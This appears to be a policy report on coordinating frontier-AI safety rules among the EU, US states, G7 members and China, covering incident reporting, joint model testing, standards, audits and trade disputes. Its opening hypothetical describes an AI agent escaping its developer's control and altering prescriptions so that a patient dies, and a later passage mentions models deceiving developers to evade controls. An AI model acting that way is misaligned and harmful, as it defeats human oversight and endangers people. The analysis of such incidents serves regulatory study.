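An American company with revenue above $500 million sells two models in Europe and the United States, a smaller one trained with 3×10^25 operations and a larger one trained with 3×10^26. The smaller model's training compute is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of the American one. The larger model exceeds both thresholds.

At noon on Monday 6 March 2028, when all three state laws apply, the company learns that an AI agent running on one of its models has escaped its control. The agent changed prescriptions at a clinic in Lyon, and a patient died. Nobody else is in danger. The company has signed the EU's code.

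| Who must hear from the company | If it was the smaller model | If it was the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By 16 March | By 16 March |
| New York | No duty | By noon on 9 March |
| Illinois | No duty | By noon on 9 March |
| California | No duty | By 21 March |
| US federal government | No duty | No duty |
| Japan, Britain and Canada | No duty | No duty |

If the larger model's agent was still active and might kill someone else, the company would also have to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on Tuesday. If the agent had done serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, the EU's deadline would be 8 March. If the incident happened in December 2026, before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, the company would have to report only to the EU and, for the larger model, to California.

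If the smaller model caused the same death, no American state would have a right to be told about it. Governments also don't necessarily share the reports they do receive. California's law lists the bodies that may receive a report from the state: its legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The Illinois bill has a similar list. New York's law allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator. British and Japanese officials, whose hospitals might use the same agent, could easily learn about the death from the newspapers rather than from an American regulator.

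The definitions of an incident also differ. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident generally requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls also counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified, because OpenAI's agent injured nobody and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's definition is wider and includes serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

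### Is there already a common floor?

A large developer with a model above both thresholds already faces very nearly a common standard. The EU and the three states all require it to have a written safety framework, decide which capabilities would be dangerous, assess its models against them, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. California's list of catastrophic dangers also overlaps with three of the four risks in the EU's code, all except harmful manipulation. In a statement in October 2026, the chair also noted several converging approaches within the G7 members' own jurisdictions, according to 春夏冬.

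But this minimum covers only paperwork and procedure. None of the four laws sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. Developers in the EU also propose their own limits, though the Commission can challenge a limit that is too lax. In the American states, a developer with a weak framework complies as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and does not mislead anyone about it.

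Much of the G7 also lacks minimum binding rules. The AI Act applies in France, Germany and Italy, but the United States has binding rules in only three states, and Japan, Britain and Canada have none. People in Japan and Britain still benefit when foreign rules make a model safer, but their governments have no legal way to keep that benefit if the EU or California weakens its rules.

The easiest common standard to reach would be one that the biggest developers already follow. Japan, Britain and Canada could copy the shared parts of the European and American texts into their own laws, and companies would have few new documents to write. The countries would need a new negotiation to agree on a common limit for how much danger is acceptable.

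### Matching the clauses

Regulators could start with a crosswalk, a list of which clauses in one set of rules correspond to which clauses in another. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already prepared crosswalks between its voluntary AI guidance and guidance from Japan and Singapore. The table is a crosswalk of the main duties on frontier models.

| Subject | EU code of practice | American state laws | How well they match |
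|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it, follow it and send it to the AI Office | Write it, follow it and publish it | Well; one document could serve for both |
| Report on each model | Send a detailed report to the AI Office | Publish summaries of the risk assessments | Partly; the European report is longer and mostly confidential |
| Security of the model weights | State which attackers the safeguards must stop, and stop them | Describe how the developer protects unreleased weights | Partly; the EU expects a result |
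| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days or 72 hours, and within 24 hours in an emergency | Well on the form, badly on the definition |
| Outside checks | Independent experts test the model | In Illinois, an auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law | Badly; they check different things |

A crosswalk saves companies work even if no law changes, because they can see which parts of a document they can reuse. It also shows governments where they really disagree. The OECD could easily prepare one for all the G7 members and include the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.

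Publishing such a table requires no legal authority because the table is not binding. The AI Office could still reject a framework that meets California's requirements.

### Testing models in the same way

Crosswalks compare what governments ask for, but two laboratories can follow the same instruction and get different results. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task on 20% of its attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will measure a 20% success rate, while one that allows five attempts and counts any success will measure about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If their governments both treat a rate of 50% or more as dangerous, they will reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

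The evaluation network has worked on this problem since government institutes founded it in November 2024. Its ten original members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have published three joint testing exercises.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test in 2024. The testers all tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, measuring its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it made up facts about a text it was given. They found seemingly minor differences in method could change the results.

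*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. Testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around the safeguards. People and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge did not always agree with the people. An English-language test could therefore make a model look safer than it is in other languages. The paper lists participants from all ten original members except the United States.

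In the third exercise, in 2025, the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The members tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in the testing method than in ranking the models, because an agent's score depends on many settings, such as how many attempts it gets and how long it may work.

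These exercises are the best evidence that governments can build a common standard by starting with joint testing. Testers from very different countries agreed on tasks, ran them and published what went wrong. But none of the three covered biological weapons, where a wrong result could do the most harm and governments are most reluctant to share their test questions.

No institute needs a new law to share a method or take part in a joint test. NIST's AI centre can do this for the United States and has done so before. The obstacle is the order of 2 June, which puts the most important American cyber tests in a classified process under an intelligence service. Close allies may see some of the results through intelligence channels, but Kenya and Singapore probably will not.

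### Technical standards

A method that works can become a technical standard, a published document that describes how to do something. The October statement named three groups of standards bodies whose work the G7 could use. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) write international standards. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and ETSI covers telecommunications and related technology.

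ISO and IEC already have a standard for managing AI in an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and improve its procedures, much as older ISO standards do for quality and information security. An accredited firm can certify that the company meets it. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 of 2025, sets requirements for the certification firms. It gives governments a common definition of a competent auditor, which is useful groundwork for recognising foreign audits.

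However, these standards apply to a bank's chatbot as well as to a frontier model. A certificate shows that a developer has a system for managing risks, but not whether its latest model can help someone make a virus.

European standards have a legal effect that international ones lack. If the Commission accepts a CEN or CENELEC standard under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. But the two bodies have worked mostly on high-risk systems, and they are late. White & Case notes that many of the standards are still in development, which is one reason for the EU's postponement. For frontier models, the code of practice serves in place of a standard until one exists.

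CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC that let both sides adopt the same text. An international standard for testing frontier models could therefore become a European one without being renegotiated from scratch.

A common standard could also take effect in the United States without new legislation. The first of the ten topics in the Californian, New York and Illinois frameworks is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A company could ignore the new standard, but it would have to say so publicly. If it promised to follow the standard and then didn't, the state could fine the company for breaching its own framework.

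An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, and by then developers will have replaced their models several times. It would be better to standardise things that change little, such as the definition of an incident or the contents of a test report, and to leave the test questions to the institutes.

### Recognising another country's audit

If a Chicago firm audits an American developer under the Illinois law and finds no problems, could the AI Office accept the result instead of doing its own check?

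Under the present rules, an Illinois audit would give the EU useful but insufficient information. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor's report describes whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. A developer that set itself lax limits and kept to them could pass. The independent testers in the EU's code examine what the model can do. Their report would not satisfy Illinois either, because it would not cover the developer's internal controls. Before relying on each other's reports, the two governments would have to agree on an audit that covers both the model's capabilities and the developer's controls.

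They would also need legal authority. The EU has a clear procedure for this. The Council, which represents the member states, authorises the Commission to negotiate an agreement with another country. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems under such an agreement, but this does not extend to frontier models, since no outside body has to approve them before they go on sale. The EU would therefore have to decide what a foreign audit could replace.

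The EU's past attempt at mutual recognition with the United States was slow and only partly successful. The agreement, signed in 1998, covered six sectors. The parts on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic interference worked, but the part on electrical safety failed. For medicines, each side agreed in principle to accept the other's factory inspections, but the American regulator did not recognise the authorities of all EU countries until July 2019, 21 years after the signing. Before it could do so, Congress had to give the regulator clear power to rely on foreign inspections, which it did in 2012, and officials had to assess one another's inspectors country by country.

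For frontier AI, the United States does not yet have an equivalent of the medicines regulator. Developers do not need a federal agency to approve a frontier model or its audit, so no agency can accept a European approval in place of its own. The president could sign an agreement with the EU, but he would have no federal safety requirement to offer in return. Congress would have to create such a requirement, or at least name an agency and allow it to recognise foreign audits.

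American states have AI requirements, but the constitution forbids them to sign treaties and requires the consent of Congress for a state's agreement or compact with a foreign power. States can still make some less formal arrangements. In 2014 California linked its carbon permit market with Quebec's, so that companies in each place could use permits from the other. The first Trump administration sued, and a federal court ruled in California's favour in 2020. The arrangement was easier to defend because the two governments had kept separate laws and either could leave. California might be able to coordinate with the EU on AI in a similar way, although the administration would very likely sue again.

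A state can also recognise foreign rules without an agreement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would treat developers as complying with its requirements if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The bill has a serious drawback, because it would shield developers from liability for critical harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. But a legislature could adopt the clause on EU rules without the liability shield. Doing so would not require the EU's permission or give the EU any power over Illinois.

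By contrast, the Senate's version of the law Illinois passed in July lets only federal rules substitute for the state's own. California and New York have similar clauses for incident reporting. None of the three mentions the EU or any other foreign government.

Britain, Japan and Canada could sign an agreement with the EU more easily, since each has a national government that can negotiate for the whole country. But they have no legal requirement that a European audit could meet. Until they pass one, they could accept European audit results informally, which would save their own institutes some work but give the EU nothing enforceable in return.

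### What Washington could do without Congress

The clauses about federal rules in the California and New York laws give the US government a little-noticed way to set incident-reporting standards. Either state can let developers follow federal guidance instead of the state's own rule, provided that the guidance aims to deal with catastrophic risk and its standards for reporting incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. In California, a developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the guidance breaks state law, so voluntary federal guidance would become enforceable for every company that opted in.

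NIST could write such guidance under its existing powers and use a form agreed with the other G7 members. The deadlines are easy to combine by taking the shortest one in each case: 24 hours if lives are in danger, 48 hours for serious damage to critical infrastructure and 72 hours for everything else. A developer that kept to these would meet the deadlines of the EU's code and all three states. The AI Office could accept the same form, and Japan, Britain and Canada could ask for copies.

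Illinois would be harder to include, because it accepts a federal text only if it also requires independent audits. Developers could still send the state the common form within 72 hours. The governments would also have to agree on a definition of "incident" at least as broad as the EU's, or companies would report too little to the EU.

This would join only one part of the rules, but that part could have alerted the Australian government to the Medicare breach sooner. The administration would have to ask NIST for the guidance. The June order gives federal agencies many tasks, from patching software to recruiting cybersecurity specialists, but setting up a system for reporting AI incidents is not one of them.

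## Does rivalry between the United States and the EU rule out a common regime?

NIST needs no new law to write guidance on reporting AI incidents, but a reporting form that also works in Europe would require the United States and the EU to cooperate while they are quarrelling about technology and tariffs. Their quarrel combines three conflicts: industry (who earns money from AI), authority (whose rules bind American companies) and dependence (which side can cut off the other).

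These three conflicts make a broad US–EU agreement on AI unlikely for now. A narrow agreement on frontier safety is more realistic, because none of the conflicts is mainly about how to test a model or report an accident. The two sides already accept much of each other's aircraft safety work, despite a long dispute over subsidies for Boeing and Airbus.

### Who earns from AI

The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American technology. Scott describes its plan to export an "American AI technology stack" of hardware and software, often with public financing. European governments want a larger share of the money, and in November 2026 EU leaders discussed a digital services tax, which a company pays on its local revenue even if it books its profits elsewhere. According to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, it would apply to companies with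 more than €750 million in revenue worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe. Amazon, Google and Meta would all have to pay it.

The US State Department objected. Trump had already threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning digital services taxes, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported in June. But the EU is divided too. Every member state would have to approve the tax, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, firmly opposes it.

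The dispute could also hurt AI developers. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions in retaliation for EU taxes, fines and rules. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French developer Mistral AI among the companies the USTR named. Mistral seems to be involved mainly because it is a European company that sells to Americans.

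A dispute over taxes gives neither side a reason to want unsafe models. The risk is that one side will hold up cooperation on safety to get its way on taxes.

### Whose rules bind American companies

Two EU laws cause most of the friction over authority. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest online platforms can treat competitors, for example by forbidding a search engine to favour its owner's other services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content. American officials say these laws target American companies and that the DSA restricts free speech. David Sacks, a White House official, compared European regulation to "a digital speed trap" and a tariff, according to *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (The Indian Express, 2026).

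The Commission denies that it discriminates. In July 2026, 25 Republican members of Congress asked Trump for trade action against the EU's digital rules, complaining that the DMA covered Amazon but not the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to InfoCom's *Επιστολή 25 βουλευτών ζητά εμπορική αντίδραση των ΗΠΑ για τον DMA* (2026). The complaint about Chinese retailers was reasonable, but the DMA's coverage depends on the number of European users, and it does apply to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

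The Trump administration has used steel tariffs as leverage. In July 2025 the two sides agreed a truce at Turnberry, Scotland, that capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15% but left those on steel and aluminium at 50%. Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hinted that a reduction would depend on the EU relaxing its digital rules. The administration repeated the warning in October 2026, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quoted on social media. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the DMA, had already rejected such a trade in March, saying the law was not an opening offer in trade talks, according to N1's *Bruxellesu prekipjelo?*.

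The United States and the EU have at least begun to talk. In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that they were discussing the EU's Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026) cites a Handelsblatt report that Henna Virkkunen would lead the talks for the European Commission.

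On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million for allegedly favouring its own search services and app store. Greer responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs if it finds a foreign practice unfair. Hallam notes in *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (2026) that Trump wrongly claimed the EU had fined American companies without explanation.

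Softer digital rules would not end the trade dispute. The USTR proposed a 15% tariff in November 2026 in response to alleged overcapacity in manufacturing, according to *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026). On 1 December, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported that Trump was still threatening new tariffs on EU goods.

The pressure has probably made the Commission more cautious. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* relays a Financial Times report that tariff threats influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies. One European official said the Commission avoided unnecessary provocations. Anthony Whelan, its most senior competition official, denied that such pressure kept it from opening investigations, and the Google fine partly supports his denial.

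The administration has put much less pressure on the rules for frontier models. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code that July anyway, and most of the leading American developers signed it. The administration might react more strongly if one of them received a large fine under the AI Act.

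### Who can cut off whom

Europe was already anxious about depending on the United States before the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes the White House's attempt to annex Greenland earlier in the year as the turning point for European officials. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* calls technological dependence a strategic liability for Europe.

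The Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the restriction. The package consists of two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, and two strategies, one on open-source software and one on digital technology in the energy sector (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Parliament and the member states have to approve the laws.

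The proposal on cloud computing and AI would have the most direct effect on American developers. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* lists four levels of assurance that public bodies could require of a supplier:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The supplier can show that it is independent of non-EU countries.
3. The supplier meets European criteria for ownership, control and staff.
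4. The whole supply chain is transparent and free from interference by non-EU countries.

An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could probably meet the first level. It would struggle to meet the second, because the US government could still order it to cut off customers, and its ownership would be a problem at the third. Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) reports that European firms would get preference only in the most sensitive contracts. The package therefore also adds to the conflict over industry, but it would leave most of the European market open.

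According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud computing and AI are mostly targets for mobilising money. Much of it would have to come from private investors, who may not want to build data centres that cost more to run than American ones.

The restriction on Anthropic then gave supporters of the package a vivid example. Macron told reporters it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, according to Newsday. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said losing access could leave Europe and other regions extremely vulnerable. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said Europe also had to catch up, The National reports.

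A government that depends on American models has a reason to accept American conditions, which is why European leaders lobbied to join the trusted partners scheme. But it also has a reason to avoid any arrangement that increases its dependence. It would be hard to persuade the French government to accept a shared test that only American laboratories could run, and much easier if the EU's own testers could run and repeat it.

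### The Trade and Technology Council

The two sides used to have a forum for such problems, the Trade and Technology Council, which President Biden and EU leaders created in June 2021. American cabinet members and European commissioners co-chaired it, and officials in ten working groups dealt with subjects from chip supply chains to technical standards. The council was not based on a treaty and could not make rules.

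The EU-US Trade and Technology Council did some useful work on AI. In December 2022 it published a joint roadmap on evaluating AI and managing its risks. The two sides promised to develop shared definitions, cooperate on international standards and monitor existing and new risks. By the following May they had agreed definitions of 65 terms.

At the same meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, the council's ministers announced plans for a voluntary AI code of conduct that other countries would be invited to join. Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, wanted a draft within weeks because the AI Act would take years to apply. But G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima process less than two weeks earlier, and it already included the United States, the EU and several of the countries likely to join the code. American and European officials moved the work there and never issued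 a separate transatlantic code. The most widely accepted text on frontier AI therefore began partly as a US–EU project.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The ministers announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, and promised to consult businesses and others on the council's future. They did not meet again before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration let the council lapse without formally abolishing it.

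ITIF counts the council as a failure "after reams of meetings". ITIF was arguing for retaliation against the EU, so it had a reason to emphasise how little the talks had achieved. Its verdict is largely right about trade, since the council settled neither the steel tariffs nor the dispute over the DMA, but it is too harsh about AI. The council lacked a permanent staff to continue the work when ministers lost interest, a role the OECD filled for the Reporting Framework.

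### The Brussels effect

The EU might be able to set common rules without American agreement, through the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term for EU rules that companies choose to follow worldwide. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she identified five conditions for it.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| A large market | Yes; the EU has about 450 million consumers |
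| The capacity to enforce rules | Partly; the Commission has had its powers over frontier models only since August 2026 |
| A willingness to set strict rules | Mostly, although the EU has postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems |
| A target that cannot move away | Yes; a developer cannot take its European customers to another country |
| One version is cheaper than several | Yes for training and security, often no for features |

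The last condition needs the most care. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If the EU's code leads the developer to guard the model's weights better, Americans benefit too, because a thief in either place would get the same model. But the developer can easily vary the software around the model from one region to another. Apple, for example, withheld Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU for several months in 2024 and 2025, and blamed the DMA.

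Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread in this way. Some evidence supports their prediction. Leading developers generally publish one safety framework rather than separate European and American ones. According to Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026), Virkkunen told AFP in September 2026 that most large developers were already cooperating voluntarily with the Commission and understood that they had to respect its rules to operate in Europe.

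However, Virkkunen was defending her own law, and the leading developers' first safety frameworks predate the EU's requirement, so those frameworks are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. The best evidence would be a developer changing a model worldwide because the AI Office objected to it, but there is no clear public example.

Other legislatures can also copy EU law, and Bradford treats this copying as a separate form of the Brussels effect. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does on high-risk ones. Japan has chosen a much lighter law. For frontier models, California's law may prove at least as influential as the EU's, since New York and Illinois have copied most of it.

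Bradford's theory also depends on the Commission continuing to enforce its rules. When the Trump administration ties steel tariffs to the DMA, it makes enforcement more expensive for the EU, while the companies themselves may not have to do anything.

### When the two largest markets disagree

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, is more sceptical that one power can set global rules alone. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argued that governments with large markets decide whether common standards work, and that for most economic regulation these were the United States and the EU. The two can press others to follow when they agree, but an international organisation cannot make up for their disagreement.

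Drezner expected such a disagreement to produce either rival standards or what he calls sham standards. Rival standards arise when each power recruits other countries to its own rules. In his main example, genetically modified food, the EU required special approval and labels, the United States did not, and each tried to win over other governments. A sham standard is a common text with weak monitoring and enforcement, which lets governments take credit for cooperating without changing much.

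The Hiroshima Code of Conduct fits Drezner's description of a sham standard fairly well, because it has no pass marks and no audits. In 2023 the EU was about to pass a binding law and the Biden administration had little prospect of getting one through Congress, but both could accept a vague voluntary code.

But "sham" is a harsh word for a code that led many of the leading Western developers to publish reports. Drezner's account also does not explain why European and American rules for frontier models became more alike while relations between the two governments worsened. Lawmakers on both sides drew on the same company frameworks without waiting for a summit. This fits Scott's observation that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance even as they trust each other less.

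Rival standards could emerge in the future. Washington promotes light regulation through the G20 and security through Pax Silica, while several European governments support the Call for Control and the Paris Call. So far, some governments have signed texts from both camps. The rivalry would be clearer if the two sides adopted incompatible tests for frontier models and refused to consider each other's results.

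### Two games

How to reach an agreement depends on why the United States and the EU have not already reached one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the benefit to the United States first and the benefit to the EU second.

In the undercutting game, each side can attract business by having laxer rules than the other.

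| | EU is strict | EU is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **US is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the EU is strict, the United States gets a payoff of 3 for being strict and 4 for being lax. If the EU is lax, those payoffs fall to 0 and 1. The United States does better with lax rules either way, and so does the EU. Both therefore end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

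To solve this problem, the two sides need monitoring and a penalty for cheating, because each gains by breaking a promise to be strict. Any penalty greater than 1 would work here, since a government that undercut a strict partner would then get less than 3. Repetition can also help. Suppose cheating once ends cooperation for good. Cheating would then gain a government 1 immediately but lose it 2 in every later round, so it will keep its promise if it gives each round at least a third of the weight of the one before. A government that expects to lose the next election might give later rounds less weight than that and break its promise.

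In the rulebook game, both sides want a single rule, but each prefers its own.

| | EU uses the American rule | EU uses the European rule |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the American rule** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses the European rule** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Here neither side has a reason to cheat. If both are using the European rule, the United States would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0 by going back to its own. The difficulty is agreeing on which rule to use, which the two sides can resolve by bargaining. The United States might decide the format of a safety framework and the EU the definition of an incident. They could also adopt a text that belongs to neither, such as an ISO standard or an OECD questionnaire.

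For frontier safety procedures, the evidence fits the rulebook game better. Developers already write frameworks and report incidents under both European and American state laws, and a single form for both would save them work. American states have also been adding requirements. Illinois would have had little reason to require audits if its only aim were to attract developers with lax rules.

The undercutting game better describes limits on releasing dangerous models. Such a limit could stop a developer from selling a profitable product while a competitor elsewhere sold a similar one. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, has a lot of business to lose, and its law contains no such limit. Governments that want one will have to arrange inspections and penalties, which are much harder to negotiate than a reporting form.

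Both games assume that each government wants a common rule. If Washington thought that strict rules on both sides would let China overtake it, it might value joint strict rules at 0 instead of 3. It would then prefer lax rules everywhere, and monitoring would not help because the two sides would have no shared goal to protect. The Trump administration's refusal to join even a non-binding statement in October suggests that this is close to its view of joint commitments, but its own checks on frontier models suggest that it sees some value in testing. Europeans are therefore more likely to get its cooperation on comparing test results than on limiting releases.

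### Data transfers and aircraft

The United States and the EU have tried to connect their rules before, with very different results. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad freely only if the Commission finds that the receiving country protects it adequately. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so in 2000 the two sides set up Safe Harbor, under which American companies promised to follow a list of privacy principles.

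After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that allowed such transfers. The two sides replaced it with the Privacy Shield in 2016, but the court struck that down in July 2020 because American intelligence agencies could reach Europeans' data without adequate limits and Europeans had no proper way to challenge this. A third arrangement followed in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, but the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

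Cooperation on aviation has gone much better. The two sides signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008, which took effect in 2011. When the American regulator has certified a new Boeing, its European counterpart concentrates on the points where the rules differ or the design is new, and the Americans treat an Airbus in much the same way. A joint board deals with disagreements, and either regulator can still refuse an aircraft. This flexibility helped the agreement survive the 737 MAX crashes.

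The aviation agreement also survived an industrial rivalry. The United States and the EU fought over subsidies for Boeing and Airbus at the World Trade Organization from 2004 to 2021, and each imposed tariffs on billions of dollars of the other's goods. In July 2026, the US Trade Representative was still complaining about a state-backed loan to Airbus. American and European aviation regulators kept working together because a crash is bad for everyone who sells aircraft. A conflict over who profits from a technology therefore does not rule out a common safety regime.

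In aviation, the United States and the EU had regulators with similar jobs, their technical rules already matched closely, and each had aircraft to sell to the other. In data protection, American companies mostly made promises about their own conduct, and the United States had no matching requirement to offer. The main obstacle was surveillance, which neither the companies nor the Commission could change. A political deal was not enough either, because European judges could overturn it.

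The United States and the EU share an important safety interest in frontier AI, as they do in aviation, because neither wants a model to escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. In other ways, frontier AI is closer to data protection. The trade is lopsided, the United States has no federal AI regulator, and it has put its main cyber tests under an intelligence agency. If the Commission relied on a secret American test to decide that a model met EU law, someone could challenge the decision in court, much as Max Schrems challenged the Commission's decisions on data transfers to the United States.

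The two governments could reduce that risk by starting with unclassified work, such as a common incident form and tests that both sides can repeat. NIST and the AI Office could do most of this work without either government making concessions in the disputes over Google and steel, if trade officials on both sides did not interfere.

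## Can rules among democracies work without China?

NIST and the EU's AI Office could agree on a common incident form, but DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make some of China's most capable models, might never fill it in. The AI Act covers these companies if they supply a general-purpose model in Europe, but no G7 government can inspect a laboratory in Beijing. The companies also release many models with open weights, so someone in Brazil can download one and run it without the company knowing.

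Rules among democracies would be worth having even without China, because the accidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened at American companies. The rules would do less against deliberate misuse, because they could probably keep a dangerous capability from criminals for only a few months if Chinese developers did not take part.

### Agree first, or include China from the start

One answer is that like-minded countries should agree among themselves and then negotiate with China from a common position. A small group can settle its rules faster, and its members can share test questions about biological weapons that they would not show a rival. A common position would also make it harder for China to divide them by offering one of them looser terms.

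The G7 has written rules without China before. In 1989 it founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and lists the countries that fall short. China joined in 2007 and accepted standards that others had written. Its banks wanted business abroad and had few alternatives to the Western financial system. Chinese AI developers, by contrast, already have a large home market and models that foreigners can download, so China has less reason to accept AI rules that others have already written.

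The opposite answer is that a closed group would leave out the country with the second most capable AI industry, encourage it to form a rival bloc and have little legitimacy with other countries. China's government makes this argument itself. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November 2026, a day after the State Department announced it, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "forming closed, exclusive groupings" (VOA, 2026). The state-owned China Daily warns of "a world of parallel AI stacks with shrinking bridges between them", which would harm innovation and safety.

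China also has its own proposal, a global AI cooperation organisation. Premier Li Qiang suggested it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that he wanted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials said it could be based in Shanghai.

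Just Security describes this as part of China's strategy of presenting itself as the champion of multilateralism, in direct opposition to American export controls. Washington would probably be as reluctant to accept a rule-making body in Shanghai as Beijing would be to accept one led by the United States. China's objection is self-interested, but it can still be valid. Kenya and South Africa, which signed the Call for Control, have good reason to want a say in the rules for models they use, and the G7 cannot give them that say.

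Including China has achieved little so far, however. China signed the non-binding Paris declaration of 2025. Three Chinese developers, including Zhipu AI (now known abroad as Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. At home, China has since 2023 generally required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register, but these rules largely concern what a model may say, particularly on politics.

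### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap in months by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. The results are a reasonable guide to China's position because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
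| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI (2026) combined many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. The average gap since January was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

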